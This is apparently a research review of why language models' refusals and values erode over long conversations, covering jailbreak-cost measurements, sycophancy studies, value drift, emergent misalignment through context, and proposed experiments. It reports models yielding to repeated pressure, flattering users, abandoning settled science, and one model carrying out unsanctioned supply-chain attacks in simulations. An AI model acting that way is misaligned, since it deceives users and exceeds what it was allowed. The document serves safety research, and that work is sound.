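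Instructing the original Qwen to assess, decide and then reply, with no extra training, raised its average safety score over the five tests from 46% to 72%. Training raised it to 93%, so the instruction alone accounts for over half of the gain. For Llama it accounts for about a fifth. An instruction can't give a model values that it lacks, so Qwen must already have been able to judge many of these conversations correctly and failed to use that judgment. The caveat about strictness applies here too, because the instruction also more than doubled Qwen's refusals on the second set of harmless requests.

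The decision step mattered more for safety than the assessment step. When the researchers removed the decision and kept the assessment, the retrained Llama did worse on the human conversations than the original model had. When they removed the assessment and kept the decision, safety fell much less, but the model refused more harmless requests. So a model can reason correctly about a user's intentions and then help anyway, as Millière observed in DeepSeek R1, unless something ties its reasoning to what it does next. This supports shallow instability, which places the fault in the step from reasoning to action. It also suggests that developers can't rely on reasoning alone to keep a model refusing under repeated pressure.

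### What it costs to break the newest models

Benchmarks of recorded attacks go out of date as developers train on them. Expert testers keep looking for kinds of pressure a developer has overlooked, so the time they need to make a current model stop refusing is a better guide to whether repairs carry over.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak. This time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Davies reported a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which is 42-fold, so the two sources probably describe the same measurements. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the increase applies to certain models and kinds of request, and that the testers found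 a universal jailbreak in every system they examined.

Jailbreaks remained possible in every system tested, as people who cite the theorem would expect, but in some systems they were no longer quick to find. By July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported two models for which a large automated search found no universal jailbreak. How hard jailbreaks are to find matters to an attacker with limited resources and to anyone estimating how often harmful help gets through.

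These figures are less relevant to the pupil, who doesn't need a universal jailbreak. He wants one note on a subject that no developer guards closely, and he may get it in minutes from a system that would take an expert a day to break.

### Gains in the model and gains from filters

A rise in the cost of jailbreaks is evidence about a model's values only if the model itself has changed. Davies attributes the improvement to investment by developers, which might go into extra training or into separate classifiers that surround the model and flag harmful exchanges. In a system with such filters,

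P(harmful reply reaches the user) = P(model complies) × P(filters miss it, given that the model complied)

Suppose the model complies 20% of the time and the filters miss 2% of harmful replies. Users then receive harmful help 0.4% of the time, as often as from an unfiltered model that complies 0.4% of the time, though only the unfiltered model has learned to refuse. If a long conversation doubled the filtered model's compliance to 40%, users would receive harmful help 0.8% of the time, and a tester might not notice that the model was refusing less.

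The warnings that Anil and colleagues added fall between the two cases, because the developer's software inserts them but they work only if the model responds by refusing.

Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. People can run open-weight models on their own computers without the developer's filters, which may account for part of that gap, and differences in safety training may account for the rest.

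The direct way to separate the two is to switch the filters off. AISI did this in September 2026 while studying a different problem, whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would launch unauthorised attacks during a cybersecurity exercise. The testers disabled OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. With the classifiers on, the testers might have missed that the newer model's own behaviour was worse. To divide the 40-fold gain in the same way, AISI would have to time the search for a jailbreak with and without the filters for each generation.

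Cisco tested commercial models without the extra filters, and the models still differed enormously in how well they resisted pressure. But we can't calculate a carry-over ratio for any of them, because developers rarely publish which kinds of pressure they trained on. A low failure rate could come from a general tendency to avoid harm or from a very long list of targeted patches, and an outside tester can't tell which if the attacks they choose are on that list.

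## Whether other values give way in the same conversation

If the pupil's chatbot praises his weak essay after forging the note, its honesty seems to have given way along with its refusal. But if it also writes 90 words when he asks for a summary of exactly 50, it may simply be getting less reliable as the conversation grows. The forged note and the flattery would then be poor evidence about its values.

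Researchers have studied all three kinds of failure, but mostly in separate conversations with different models.

### Opinions under pressure

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 chat models keep their opinions when a user pushes back. It used 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, on subjects from abortion and wealth taxes to vaccines and the shape of the Earth. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user for five turns, as a supporter of the claim, an opponent or someone undecided. The user kept asking for the model's opinion in half the conversations and debated the subject without asking for it in the rest. Another model then judged the position taken in the final reply.

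In the study, a model counts as sycophantic on a topic if it ends up endorsing the claim with a user who supports it and rejecting the claim with a user who opposes it. The median model did this on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion and on 79% when they debated with it. The abstract reports a two- to threefold rise, which doesn't match those medians. The table shows how much the models differed.

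| Model | Sycophantic when asked | Sycophantic in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |

The researchers also judged every reply in a sample of 300 conversations. When the user asked for opinions, the share of replies that took the user's side rose from 22% at the first turn to 71% at the fifth. In debates, it rose from 41% to 78%.

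Much of that rise could happen without any sycophancy. A model with a fixed opinion on every topic would agree with either the supporter or the opponent, and so would be on the user's side half the time. If a share *m* of the model's positions follow the user and the rest are fixed or neutral, then

share on the user's side ≤ m + (1 − m)/2

A share of 71% therefore requires *m* to be at least 42%, and 78% requires at least 56%. So the models were still following the user on roughly half the topics, but the rise from 22% to 50% might only mean that they revealed opinions they already had.

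The results with undecided users are a closer parallel to the erosion of refusals. Chat models often decline at first to take sides on contested subjects, but when an undecided user kept asking, the models took a side by the fourth reply in 96% of cases. This user favoured neither side, so persistence was apparently enough. Trained reluctance can evidently weaken even when nothing harmful is at stake, although staying out of politics is arguably more a developer's rule than a value.

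Nogueira and colleagues also picked 200 cases in which a model had taken a side when talking to an undecided user, then had Opus 4.6 argue the other side. The model switched sides 71% of the time, and 59% of the time when a much weaker model played the user. Some of these switches would have happened anyway, because two identical runs of a conversation produced different verdicts 21% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 switched in only 6% to 27% of cases, so developers can evidently train models to hold a position.

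Switching positions isn't obviously a fault. People ought to be open to changing their minds when they hear a good argument about pension reform, and these conversations presented only one side. Settled science is a better test because the other side has no good arguments. When users asked their opinion, all nine larger models maintained that the Earth is round, and most kept defending evolution and climate change. In debates, though, some conceded to users who rejected vaccines, climate science or evolution. A model that tells one user evolution is true and another that it is false has a problem with honesty as well as with opinions.

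Models that give up their opinions more easily may also give up their refusals more easily, but the evidence is weak. In Conley and Chang's multi-turn tests for Cisco, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than GPT-5.4, which resisted them better than Gemini 3 Pro. Models from the same three developers rank in the same order for resisting sycophancy in debate. But two rankings of three developers would match by chance one time in six, and only GPT-5.4 was the same version in both studies. Grok doesn't fit the pattern, since it was less sycophantic than GPT-5.4 but less resistant to attacks.

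Calling these models unstable raises a further difficulty, because if a model nearly always sides with the user, its behaviour on a new topic is predictable. In the thin, behavioural sense of "value", it has a stable value, which is agreeing with people. This would still count as deep instability, but the remedy would be to weaken one strong tendency rather than to supply many missing ones.

### Drift without an argument

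Values may also shift when nobody is trying to change them. *Model vs. User*, from October 2026, followed three open-weight models through ten-turn conversations about everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma set two respectable values against each other. Half of them opposed universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, to power, and the other half opposed self-direction to security. A probe scored how strongly the model's internal activity expressed each value, and the researchers took the difference:

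A_t = z_a − z_b

Here *z_a* and *z_b* are the scores for the two values at turn *t*, in standard deviations. The net drift over a conversation is A_10 − A_1.

When neither the assistant nor the simulated user was steered, Qwen3-14B drifted 0.97 towards universalism and 0.87 away from self-direction. Llama-3.1-70B drifted 0.50 towards self-direction but hardly moved between universalism and power. When the simulated user favoured one side, the assistant tended to shift towards that side.

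Some of this may reflect how such conversations unfold. On self-direction and security, Qwen's expressed leaning was strongest in its first reply, to an opening message the researchers had written, and then settled at a milder level. People discussing a dilemma may also start with principles and move to practical details without changing their values. The probe is also only moderately accurate (AUROC 0.82 to 0.84), and the researchers didn't check its readings of these conversations against human judgment.

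The same study contains evidence of stability. On average, all three models leaned towards universalism and self-direction without steering. The researchers then steered the assistant towards one value and the user towards its opposite. The side that matched the model's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 combinations, whether that side was the assistant or the user. Pressure from the user alone could reverse the weaker leaning, towards universalism, but not the stronger one, towards self-direction. Models may therefore have real leanings, and whether one survives a conversation may depend on its initial strength.

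If models have leanings of their own, a value they are instructed to hold might fade during a conversation. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested this with benevolence, or care for the people one is close to. They instructed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B to strongly value it or strongly reject it, then asked 100 questions in random order without repeating the instruction. Over 50 runs of each condition, the answers drifted towards neutral under both instructions, slightly faster when the models had been told to reject benevolence.

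After 50 questions, the effect of the instruction to reject benevolence was fading, even though the model's context contained dozens of its own answers written under that instruction. This complicates the idea that lapses sustain themselves, because the effect should have persisted if earlier replies were enough to make later ones similar. However, the questions kept changing, whereas a user who wants a forged note keeps making the same request. The study also had no runs without an instruction, so we don't know whether the models were returning to their usual level of benevolence or just giving blander answers. The fading isn't wholly reassuring, since a developer's instruction to be careful might fade in the same way.

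Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, seem to offer stronger evidence of stability. They used a large international survey to create about 1,200 fictional people with assigned values, then had language models play them in discussions of subjects such as unemployment benefits and farmers' water use. Each fictional person took part in about six conversations. By a strict standard, the characters' expressed values changed in 1.9% of cases with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with the small model Gemma-4-E4B.

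But most of these people didn't express their assigned values to begin with. On the strict measure, only 44% of GPT-4o's and 32% of Gemma's did so in their first two conversations, so what remained stable was often something other than the assigned values. When the researchers removed details such as age, country and religion for a sample of 82 people, GPT-4o's figure rose to 71%, so the models could adopt an assigned value more easily when the character had fewer other details.

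The design also made a finding of stability more likely. The researchers compared a person's first two conversations with the whole series, which included those two. Each conversation started fresh with a summary of the earlier ones, so no one faced a long argument in a single context. The low drift rates show that a character can keep its outlook from one conversation to the next, but erosion happens within a conversation and largely disappears in a new one.

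### Ordinary tasks as a control

Models have trouble in long conversations even when no values are involved. According to a summary in *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models' output gradually departs from what came earlier, often becoming incoherent or neglecting the goal. If refusals weaken for the same reason, this may reveal little about the models' values.

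Dongre and colleagues call this problem context drift and distinguish it from a change in a model's values. One of their tasks resembles the pupil's conversation without the moral question. A model had to keep rewriting a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and within a word limit, while the user made requests such as a more conversational style and then a personal anecdote. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the word limit on the second and third turns, then obeyed it again when the researchers restated the rules.

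They measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation. Call this D_t at turn *t*. Their recurrence model describes how it changes:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The term *g* is a systematic push that depends on how far the model has already drifted, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. If *g* pushes drift down when it is high and up when it is low, drift will hover around some level instead of growing for ever. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

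D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b × D_t

The expected change in drift (D) is zero when D equals −a/b. For Llama-3.1-70B, *a* was 15.5 and *b* was −1.049, which gives a level of 14.8. The line predicts that drift would fall from 20 to 14.5, or rise from 10 to 15.0.

So drift returns almost to its usual level in one turn, wherever it starts. Rearranging the formula shows why:

D_{t+1} − D* = (1 + b) × (D_t − D*)

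where D* is the usual level. The factor 1 + b is the fraction of any deviation that carries over to the next turn.

| Model and condition | *b* | Usual level | Carried over (1 + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no reminders | −1.05 | 14.8 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reminders | −1.01 | 15.7 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reminders | −1.43 | 20.4 | −0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reminders | −2.44 | 17.6 | −1.44 |

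For the larger model, almost nothing carries over from one turn to the next. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative *b* as a restoring force, but numbers drawn at random around a fixed average would produce the same result. The last row is odder, because a factor of −1.44 means that each deviation should be followed by a bigger one in the opposite direction, so drift would never settle. The conversations lasted only eight turns, giving seven turn-to-turn changes, so the fitted values are probably too rough to support much theory.

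Refusals seem to behave differently from the errors in the rewriting task, which come and go. The lapse-and-recovery formula applied earlier to GPT-OSS-20B's medical conversations has the same form, with a factor of 1 − 0.10 − 0.039, or 0.86. Most of a deviation therefore carries over into the next reply, and the decline builds up over many turns. This estimate is also rough, and it concerns a different model and measure. If it is approximately right, a model that has lapsed on a harmful request tends to stay lapsed in later replies.

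In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the usual level of drift for the smaller Llama but raised it slightly for the larger one. They worked better in a second task, in which models played customers with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the replies from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. All the models tested are now old. The method could also miss some drift, because if a conversation pulled GPT-4.1 and the tested model in the same direction, the divergence between them would not change.

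Forgetting explains the rewriting errors better than it explains the forged note. The rule about three bullet points existed only in the conversation, so later messages could make the chatbot lose track of it. The chatbot's reluctance to forge notes came from training, and the pupil kept reminding it of the request. Forgetting is a better explanation when refusal depends on instructions that a developer placed at the start of the conversation.

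A model that fails to refuse also usually still works properly. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports average performance losses of 0% to 25% after jailbreaks, depending on the ability test, for the most capable model configuration it tested.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

The best evidence that a model's values are connected is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they did not find the effect in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that someone had requested for teaching.

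The teaching example fits the persona account, since someone of good character could write insecure code for a class but wouldn't give it to an unsuspecting user.

A less dramatic explanation is that any such training wears away earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) set out to show this. If it were the whole explanation, different kinds of narrow training should expose much the same underlying behaviour. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tended to make harmful recommendations. The paper distinguishes emergent misalignment from a weakened tendency to refuse, and treats the reason for the spread as an open question.

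Erosion involves no retraining, so the more relevant question is whether misbehaviour can spread through context alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* by placing eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in a model's context, then asking it about other topics. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

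Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the reckless answers appeared as demonstrations of how to reply than when the same answers appeared as documents to consult. In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off the user's social support when it had seen the reckless answers as demonstrations, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community when it had seen them as documents.

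Another experiment separated the documents' content from the instruction that came with them. The table shows how often Gemini gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime.

| Documents in context | Instruction | Money examples | Sports examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless advice | None to continue | 0% | 1.4% |
| Reckless advice | Continue in the same way | 54.3% | 54.3% |
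| Safe advice | Continue in the same way | 0% | 0% |

Harmful text alone had almost no effect on unrelated answers, and an instruction to continue was harmless when the text was safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain these results, since a model that obeys an instruction to imitate reckless advice will be reckless. If so, the experiment is better evidence about obedience than about whether the failure of one value weakens others.

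Grok 4.1 was also susceptible, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents. Gemini stopped giving misaligned answers when a system message marked the examples as untrusted evidence. Misalignment can therefore spread through context but often does not, and a model can apparently follow a harmful pattern in one conversation without any lasting change to its values.

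No published study appears to measure a model's honesty or other values in a conversation where it refused a request and then complied. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues planted the reckless answers in the conversation as the model's own earlier replies. With no instruction to continue, Gemini and Grok gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at most 4.8% of the time.

That is some evidence against a general collapse, but the models hadn't written those replies themselves or given in to anyone. The threshold also counts only seriously misaligned answers. If the pupil's chatbot told him his weak essay was excellent, that would be the kind of dishonesty that deep instability predicts, but this test might well not have counted it.

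## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

All five explanations can account for the pupil's conversation, but they predict different results if a researcher changes one part of it and leaves the rest alone. The table gives their predictions for six such tests.

| Test | Repeated attempts | Thin refusal layer | Deception | Persona shift | Values never internalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
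| 1. Same final request after different histories | History makes no difference | Concessions raise compliance, refusals lower it | Only a misleading history raises it | Only a history that changes the character raises it | The most prominent norm wins |
| 2. A copy of the model judges the last reply | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless, until it learns the truth | Depends on the character | Follows the wording of the question |
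| 3. Other copies face unrelated tests of values | No change | No change | No change | Values change together, to fit the character | Values bend towards what the user wants |
| 4. A reminder | No effect, because nothing had weakened | Refusal returns and mostly holds | Refusal returns if the reminder exposes the falsehood | Refusal returns if the assistant persona does | Refusal returns, then gives way again |
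| 5. A repair meets new kinds of pressure | Fewer lapses, but no slope before or after | Carries over widely | Carries over to other false stories | Carries over to other changes of character | Hardly carries over, and the slope remains |
| 6. A stronger link from recognition to refusal | Fewer lapses at every turn | Refusal holds, other values stay put | Little effect | Refusal holds, other values still shift | Refusal improves only on trained cases |

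Each column assumes its explanation works alone, although different lapses may well have different causes. "Repeated attempts" means that the chance of a lapse is the same every time. The thin-layer column takes the optimistic reading, in which the model underneath still recognises harm. The last column follows Millière's account of competing norms. It was the hardest to fill in, because a model with no settled values could do almost anything.

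### Changing only the history

The first test presents one harmful request in four conditions: with no history, after neutral text, after earlier refusals and after earlier concessions. The three histories should be equally long, so that length can't explain a difference between them. The request has to stay the same word for word, because rewording can change whether a model refuses. Jordan took 265 requests that models sometimes refused, all for something usable such as instructions, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them every time.

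If refusal is equally common after all four histories, only the repeated-attempts explanation survives. Any reliable difference counts against it, except that earlier concessions could raise compliance if lapses tend to last. Earlier refusals still shouldn't change anything. A fall in refusal after a history that contains no false claims counts against the deception explanation. If concessions have no more effect than neutral text, the thin-layer account can't explain how one reply influences the next. A fall in refusal while the model's internal activity stays in its usual assistant range counts against the persona-shift explanation. If a history full of complaints about unhelpfulness lowers refusal no more than one full of warnings about harm, the most prominent norm isn't deciding the outcome.

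Jordan ran much of this test in August 2026 on nine commercial models. In one condition, each model first refused an extreme request on an unrelated subject. That raised compliance with the final request by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 points on Opus 4.5, and lowered it by 12 to 31 points on five other models. A constant chance of lapsing can't produce such differences. But the final requests asked for negative opinions about types of institution, which is very different from asking for harmful help. When Jordan used requests that models had refused on public benchmarks, refusing a larger version first didn't significantly raise compliance on any of the six models tested.

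The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Using the condition with one harmless question on the same topic as the baseline, instead of the bare request, would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models. Jordan points out that the design still lacks a condition with a harmless first question on an unrelated topic, which would show whether changing the subject itself has an effect.

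Neutral text is also hard to write. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages sway models' yes-or-no judgments. A seemingly neutral history, split evenly between yes and no verdicts on other items, shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's judgments about four times as much as filler text without verdicts. For a Llama model, the ratio was 2.5. For refusal, *ALTSTEER* (2026) found only a small effect from one harmless, related exchange before a harmful request. An internal signal associated with refusal switched on for 89.5% of requests, down from 93.0% without that exchange.

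The best template for the controls comes from work on ordinary tasks such as coding and arithmetic. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed the user's messages from finished conversations, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In a subset chosen in advance, this raised scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word to match the length of each original reply gave nearly the same gain, 0.068, so the improvement came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening them.

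Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done badly, and at least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. Chance could produce a similar figure even if single replies did little damage, because each conversation got about six tries. If a rerun had a 15% chance of turning out better by luck, six tries would produce at least one improvement in about 62% of conversations. The study therefore also needed to replay conversations without edits as a control. It did this for a subset, where editing still helped more than rerunning. Experiments on refusal need the same control, especially if they start from conversations in which the model lapsed.

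*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* found that changing the earlier conversation altered older models' compliance with the same final request. Neither that study nor Jordan's compared all four histories for a plainly harmful request.

### Questioning copies of the conversation

Asking a model whether its last reply was harmful acts as a reminder and would change its later replies. Researchers can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation after each turn, then discarding the copy.

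The second test uses two copies of the model. One takes part in the conversation and judges "its own" last reply, while the other reads the same exchange as a transcript of a conversation between strangers. Suppose the pupil's chatbot has just forged the note. If the first copy calls the note deceptive, the chatbot wasn't deceived and isn't voicing a character who sees nothing wrong with forgery. If the first copy approves and the second objects, deception is again unlikely, because a false story in the text should have misled both. That result would also count against the repeated-attempts and thin-layer explanations, under which the participant should still recognise the harm. If both copies approve but a third copy that knows the true facts objects, deception becomes the leading explanation.

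The wording of the question also needs a control. Experimenters should ask half the copies "Was that reply harmful?" and the other half "Was that reply acceptable?", about both harmful and harmless replies. If the verdict is the same under both wordings, that is evidence against the idea that the model goes along with whatever the latest message suggests. If the model condemns harmless replies too, its verdicts give no information.

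In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) show that this test can reveal quite different faults in models that behave alike. They altered the weights of two small models in three ways until the models complied with nearly every harmful request. Those altered by reinforcement learning still said that the requests broke safety policy and that a safe assistant should refuse them. Those trained to imitate harmful answers mostly lost that judgment. This is only an analogy for repeated pressure, because conversations don't alter weights.

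Even when a copy of the model correctly judges a reply harmful, it might be using information that has no influence on whether the model refuses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) transplanted parts of the internal activity between matched prompts in OLMo-3. As the transplants grew, their effect on the model's stated judgment of harm rose to 0.66 on the paper's scale, while their effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.25.

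In the third test, other copies receive tasks unrelated to the original request, such as assessing a weak essay, admitting an earlier mistake or keeping a classmate's secret. If the chatbot flatters more after forging a note than after an equally long innocent conversation, that counts against the explanations based on repeated attempts, a thin layer and deception. If its honesty doesn't change, that counts against persona shift and missing values. The direction of a change also helps separate the explanations, because a chatbot that has taken on a callous character should judge the essay more harshly, while one that defers to the user should praise it.

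The innocent conversation is essential because expressed values move even without pressure. In one condition of *Model vs. User*, a model's leaning towards one of two competing values was 2.10 standard deviations in its first reply and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second reply on. Researchers who compared only the first and tenth replies would have attributed the change to ten turns of pressure, when it had already happened by the second reply. Researchers should also include a task with no moral content, such as writing exactly 50 words, to detect a general loss of reliability.

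The experiments should measure what a model does as well as the values it states. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) scores ten basic values twice, once from what a model states and once from the dialogue it writes, and adds up the differences. It also records values that appear in a model's reasoning but not in its reply. For a lapse, this record would help show whether the chatbot considered the deception and ignored it or never considered it.

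Liu and colleagues came closest to this test when they planted reckless answers in the context and then asked about other topics. Across ten sets of reckless financial examples, the gap between presenting them as demonstrations and presenting them as documents ranged from 11 to 41 points, so testing a single script isn't enough.

### Reminders and fresh starts

Clearing the context is a useful check on whether the service changed during a study, though it can't separate these explanations. Commercial models can change without notice, and eight of the nine that Jordan tested had no fixed version. If refusals also become less common in fresh conversations over the course of a study, the service has changed.

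To test whether a reminder restores refusal, half the conversations in which the model has lapsed should receive a sentence about the harm, and the other half an equally long sentence about something unrelated, such as punctuation. The user then repeats the request and, if the model refuses, presses several more times. If refusal returns only after the sentence about harm, that counts against the repeated-attempts explanation. If refusal returns and survives further pressure, that counts against the view that the model follows whatever was said last. If a bare "remember to avoid harm" works without correcting any false claim, it is less likely that the model lapsed because it was deceived. The persona-shift explanation fails if refusal returns while the model still talks like the other character. The thin-layer explanation has trouble if the reminder does nothing even though a copy of the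 model still calls the request harmful.

The researchers should also send the reminder before harmless requests, in case it makes the model refuse everything.

Kabir and Tiganj tried something similar by telling their altered models to reflect on safety before answering. Harmfulness scores run from 1 to 5.

| Model and alteration | Before reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
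| Qwen, imitation | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama, imitation | 4.9 | 2.5 |

They conclude that reflection helps models that can still judge harm but barely helps those that can't. The Qwen results fit this well, but on Llama the imitation model improved as much as the other model despite having lost most of its ability to judge the requests. A reminder can evidently restore safe replies in a model that no longer judges harm reliably, perhaps by prompting words that usually lead to a refusal. Researchers therefore need the copies' verdicts as well as the reminder test.

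### Repairs as experiments

The fifth test measures whether a repair also works against kinds of pressure that were not in its training. If it works against many of them without making the model refuse more harmless requests, that is evidence against the missing-values explanation. A repair that works against few of them is evidence against the thin-layer explanation. The test can also check narrower claims. If training against false stories also stops the model from giving in to plain insistence, then something other than deception was contributing to the lapses. If training against complaints also prevents lapses that begin with a change of character, that is evidence against giving persona shift a special role.

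The researchers should measure refusals at several turns, before and after the repair, and fit a line such as

ln(chance of complying / chance of refusing) = a + b × turn

where *a* is the starting level and *b* the slope. Repeated attempts predicts that *b* was zero all along. If the repair lowers *a* and leaves *b* alone, as early training against many-shot attacks did, it has only delayed the lapses.

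A control model should get the same number of ordinary refusal examples, since any extra safety training may help a little. One control model isn't enough. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models from 25 collections of pretraining data. For each collection, they did three pretraining runs that differed only in their random starting point and data order, then gave two copies of each resulting model the same safety training. They then compared which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on each model.

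| What two models shared | Correlation between their weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The most effective of 91 attack templates on one pretraining run was also the most effective on a second run only 27% of the time. So a repair might seem to carry over to flattery because that run happened to resist flattery. Repeating the safety training with a new random order wouldn't reveal this, because both versions would start from the same pretrained model. A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and averages over many kinds of pressure should be more dependable than results for a single kind. But these models had at most a billion parameters, and few laboratories can afford to pretrain a large model three times to check whether the same holds.

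A repair that protects a model against one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. With the extra training, the attack success rate within ten steps fell from 98% to 75% for attacks that another model rewrites and barely changed for ready-made templates. It rose from 36% to 67% for attacks that a computer search optimises against the model's own weights.

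The sixth test strengthens the link between recognising harm and refusing, as *HARC* does, and then repeats the first four tests. If refusal still erodes in conversations where the harm signal is strong, a thin layer was not the main fault. Deception leaves little recognition to link to refusal, so a large improvement in conversations built on false stories would count against that explanation. If refusal holds and the chatbot also stops flattering, the repair changed more than one connection. The claim that there was nothing underneath worth connecting looks weaker if refusal also holds against kinds of pressure that the training never included.

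Chua and colleagues measured attack success, over-refusal and general ability, but not honesty or other values. Their comparison with ordinary refusal training on the same data is the right first control. A second is an equally large change to the model's activity that is unrelated to harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows why the second control is needed. Transplanting activity into a model seemed to restore refusal every time, but activity from harmless prompts had the same effect when inserted at the same place, so the researchers concluded that they had merely disrupted the model. About a third of the checks in that study weakened or overturned the original finding, or found nothing.

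### How many conversations

Suppose 50% of conversations with no history end in refusal and a researcher wants to detect a fall to 40% after earlier concessions. The usual formula for the number of conversations in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 385 for 0.5 and 0.4, and a slightly stricter version gives 388, so each group needs about 390 conversations.

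Ten turns from each of 39 conversations would also yield 390 replies, but they are not 390 independent observations, because a model that has lapsed tends to stay lapsed. If replies within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the replies are worth only

390 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 71

independent ones. The conversation is the unit to count. Requests matter too, since 390 conversations about one forged note reveal a lot about forged notes and little about anything else. Jordan found that precision depended mainly on the number of different requests, and calculated the uncertainty from 60 requests instead of from the thousands of conversations about them.

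The first test also compares three histories with no history, which takes about 520 conversations per group, or 2,080 for one model, if the overall risk of a false alarm is kept at 5%. Testing a prediction of "no change" takes even more conversations. A study would need about 1,570 per group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in honesty from 50% to 45%, so a study that finds no change with only 50 per group has barely tested the thin-layer view.

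*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. In the other conversations, the models' refusals mostly became firmer. This is the opposite of erosion, and the models were more capable than those Salmani and Lewis tested. But four jailbreaks in 15 conversations is compatible with a true jailbreak rate anywhere from 8% to 55%.

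### Judges, simulated users and filters

Most studies use another model to label the replies, and its mistakes make real differences look smaller. In an audit by Liu and colleagues, the model used as a judge flagged 85.1% of the answers that people had labeled misaligned and correctly cleared 98.9% of the rest. With a judge that accurate, true misalignment rates of 50% and 40% would be measured as 43.1% and 34.7%, and detecting the difference would take about 530 conversations per group instead of 390.

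Larger samples don't help when the judge's mistakes differ between groups. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that adding a refusal phrase to a harmful reply can make a safety classifier label it harmless. This is a particular danger in the reminder test, where a chatbot might reply that it can't condone deception and then write the note anyway. The classifier could count that reply as a recovery. Human labels only partly solve this problem. When two of the researchers on Chang's team labelled 1,200 replies as refusals or not, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

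Simulated users can also distort the results. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA*, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a model to play the attacker. Even that model declined to write three messages, all in conversations with Gemini, which made Gemini look slightly more resistant than it was. The attacker could also drift from its goal as a conversation grew longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that two models in conversation generally become more agreeable and less adversarial over time. Refusals will look stable if the simulated user stops pressing, and weaker if it learns from every reply, even if the model is as resistant as it was at the start.

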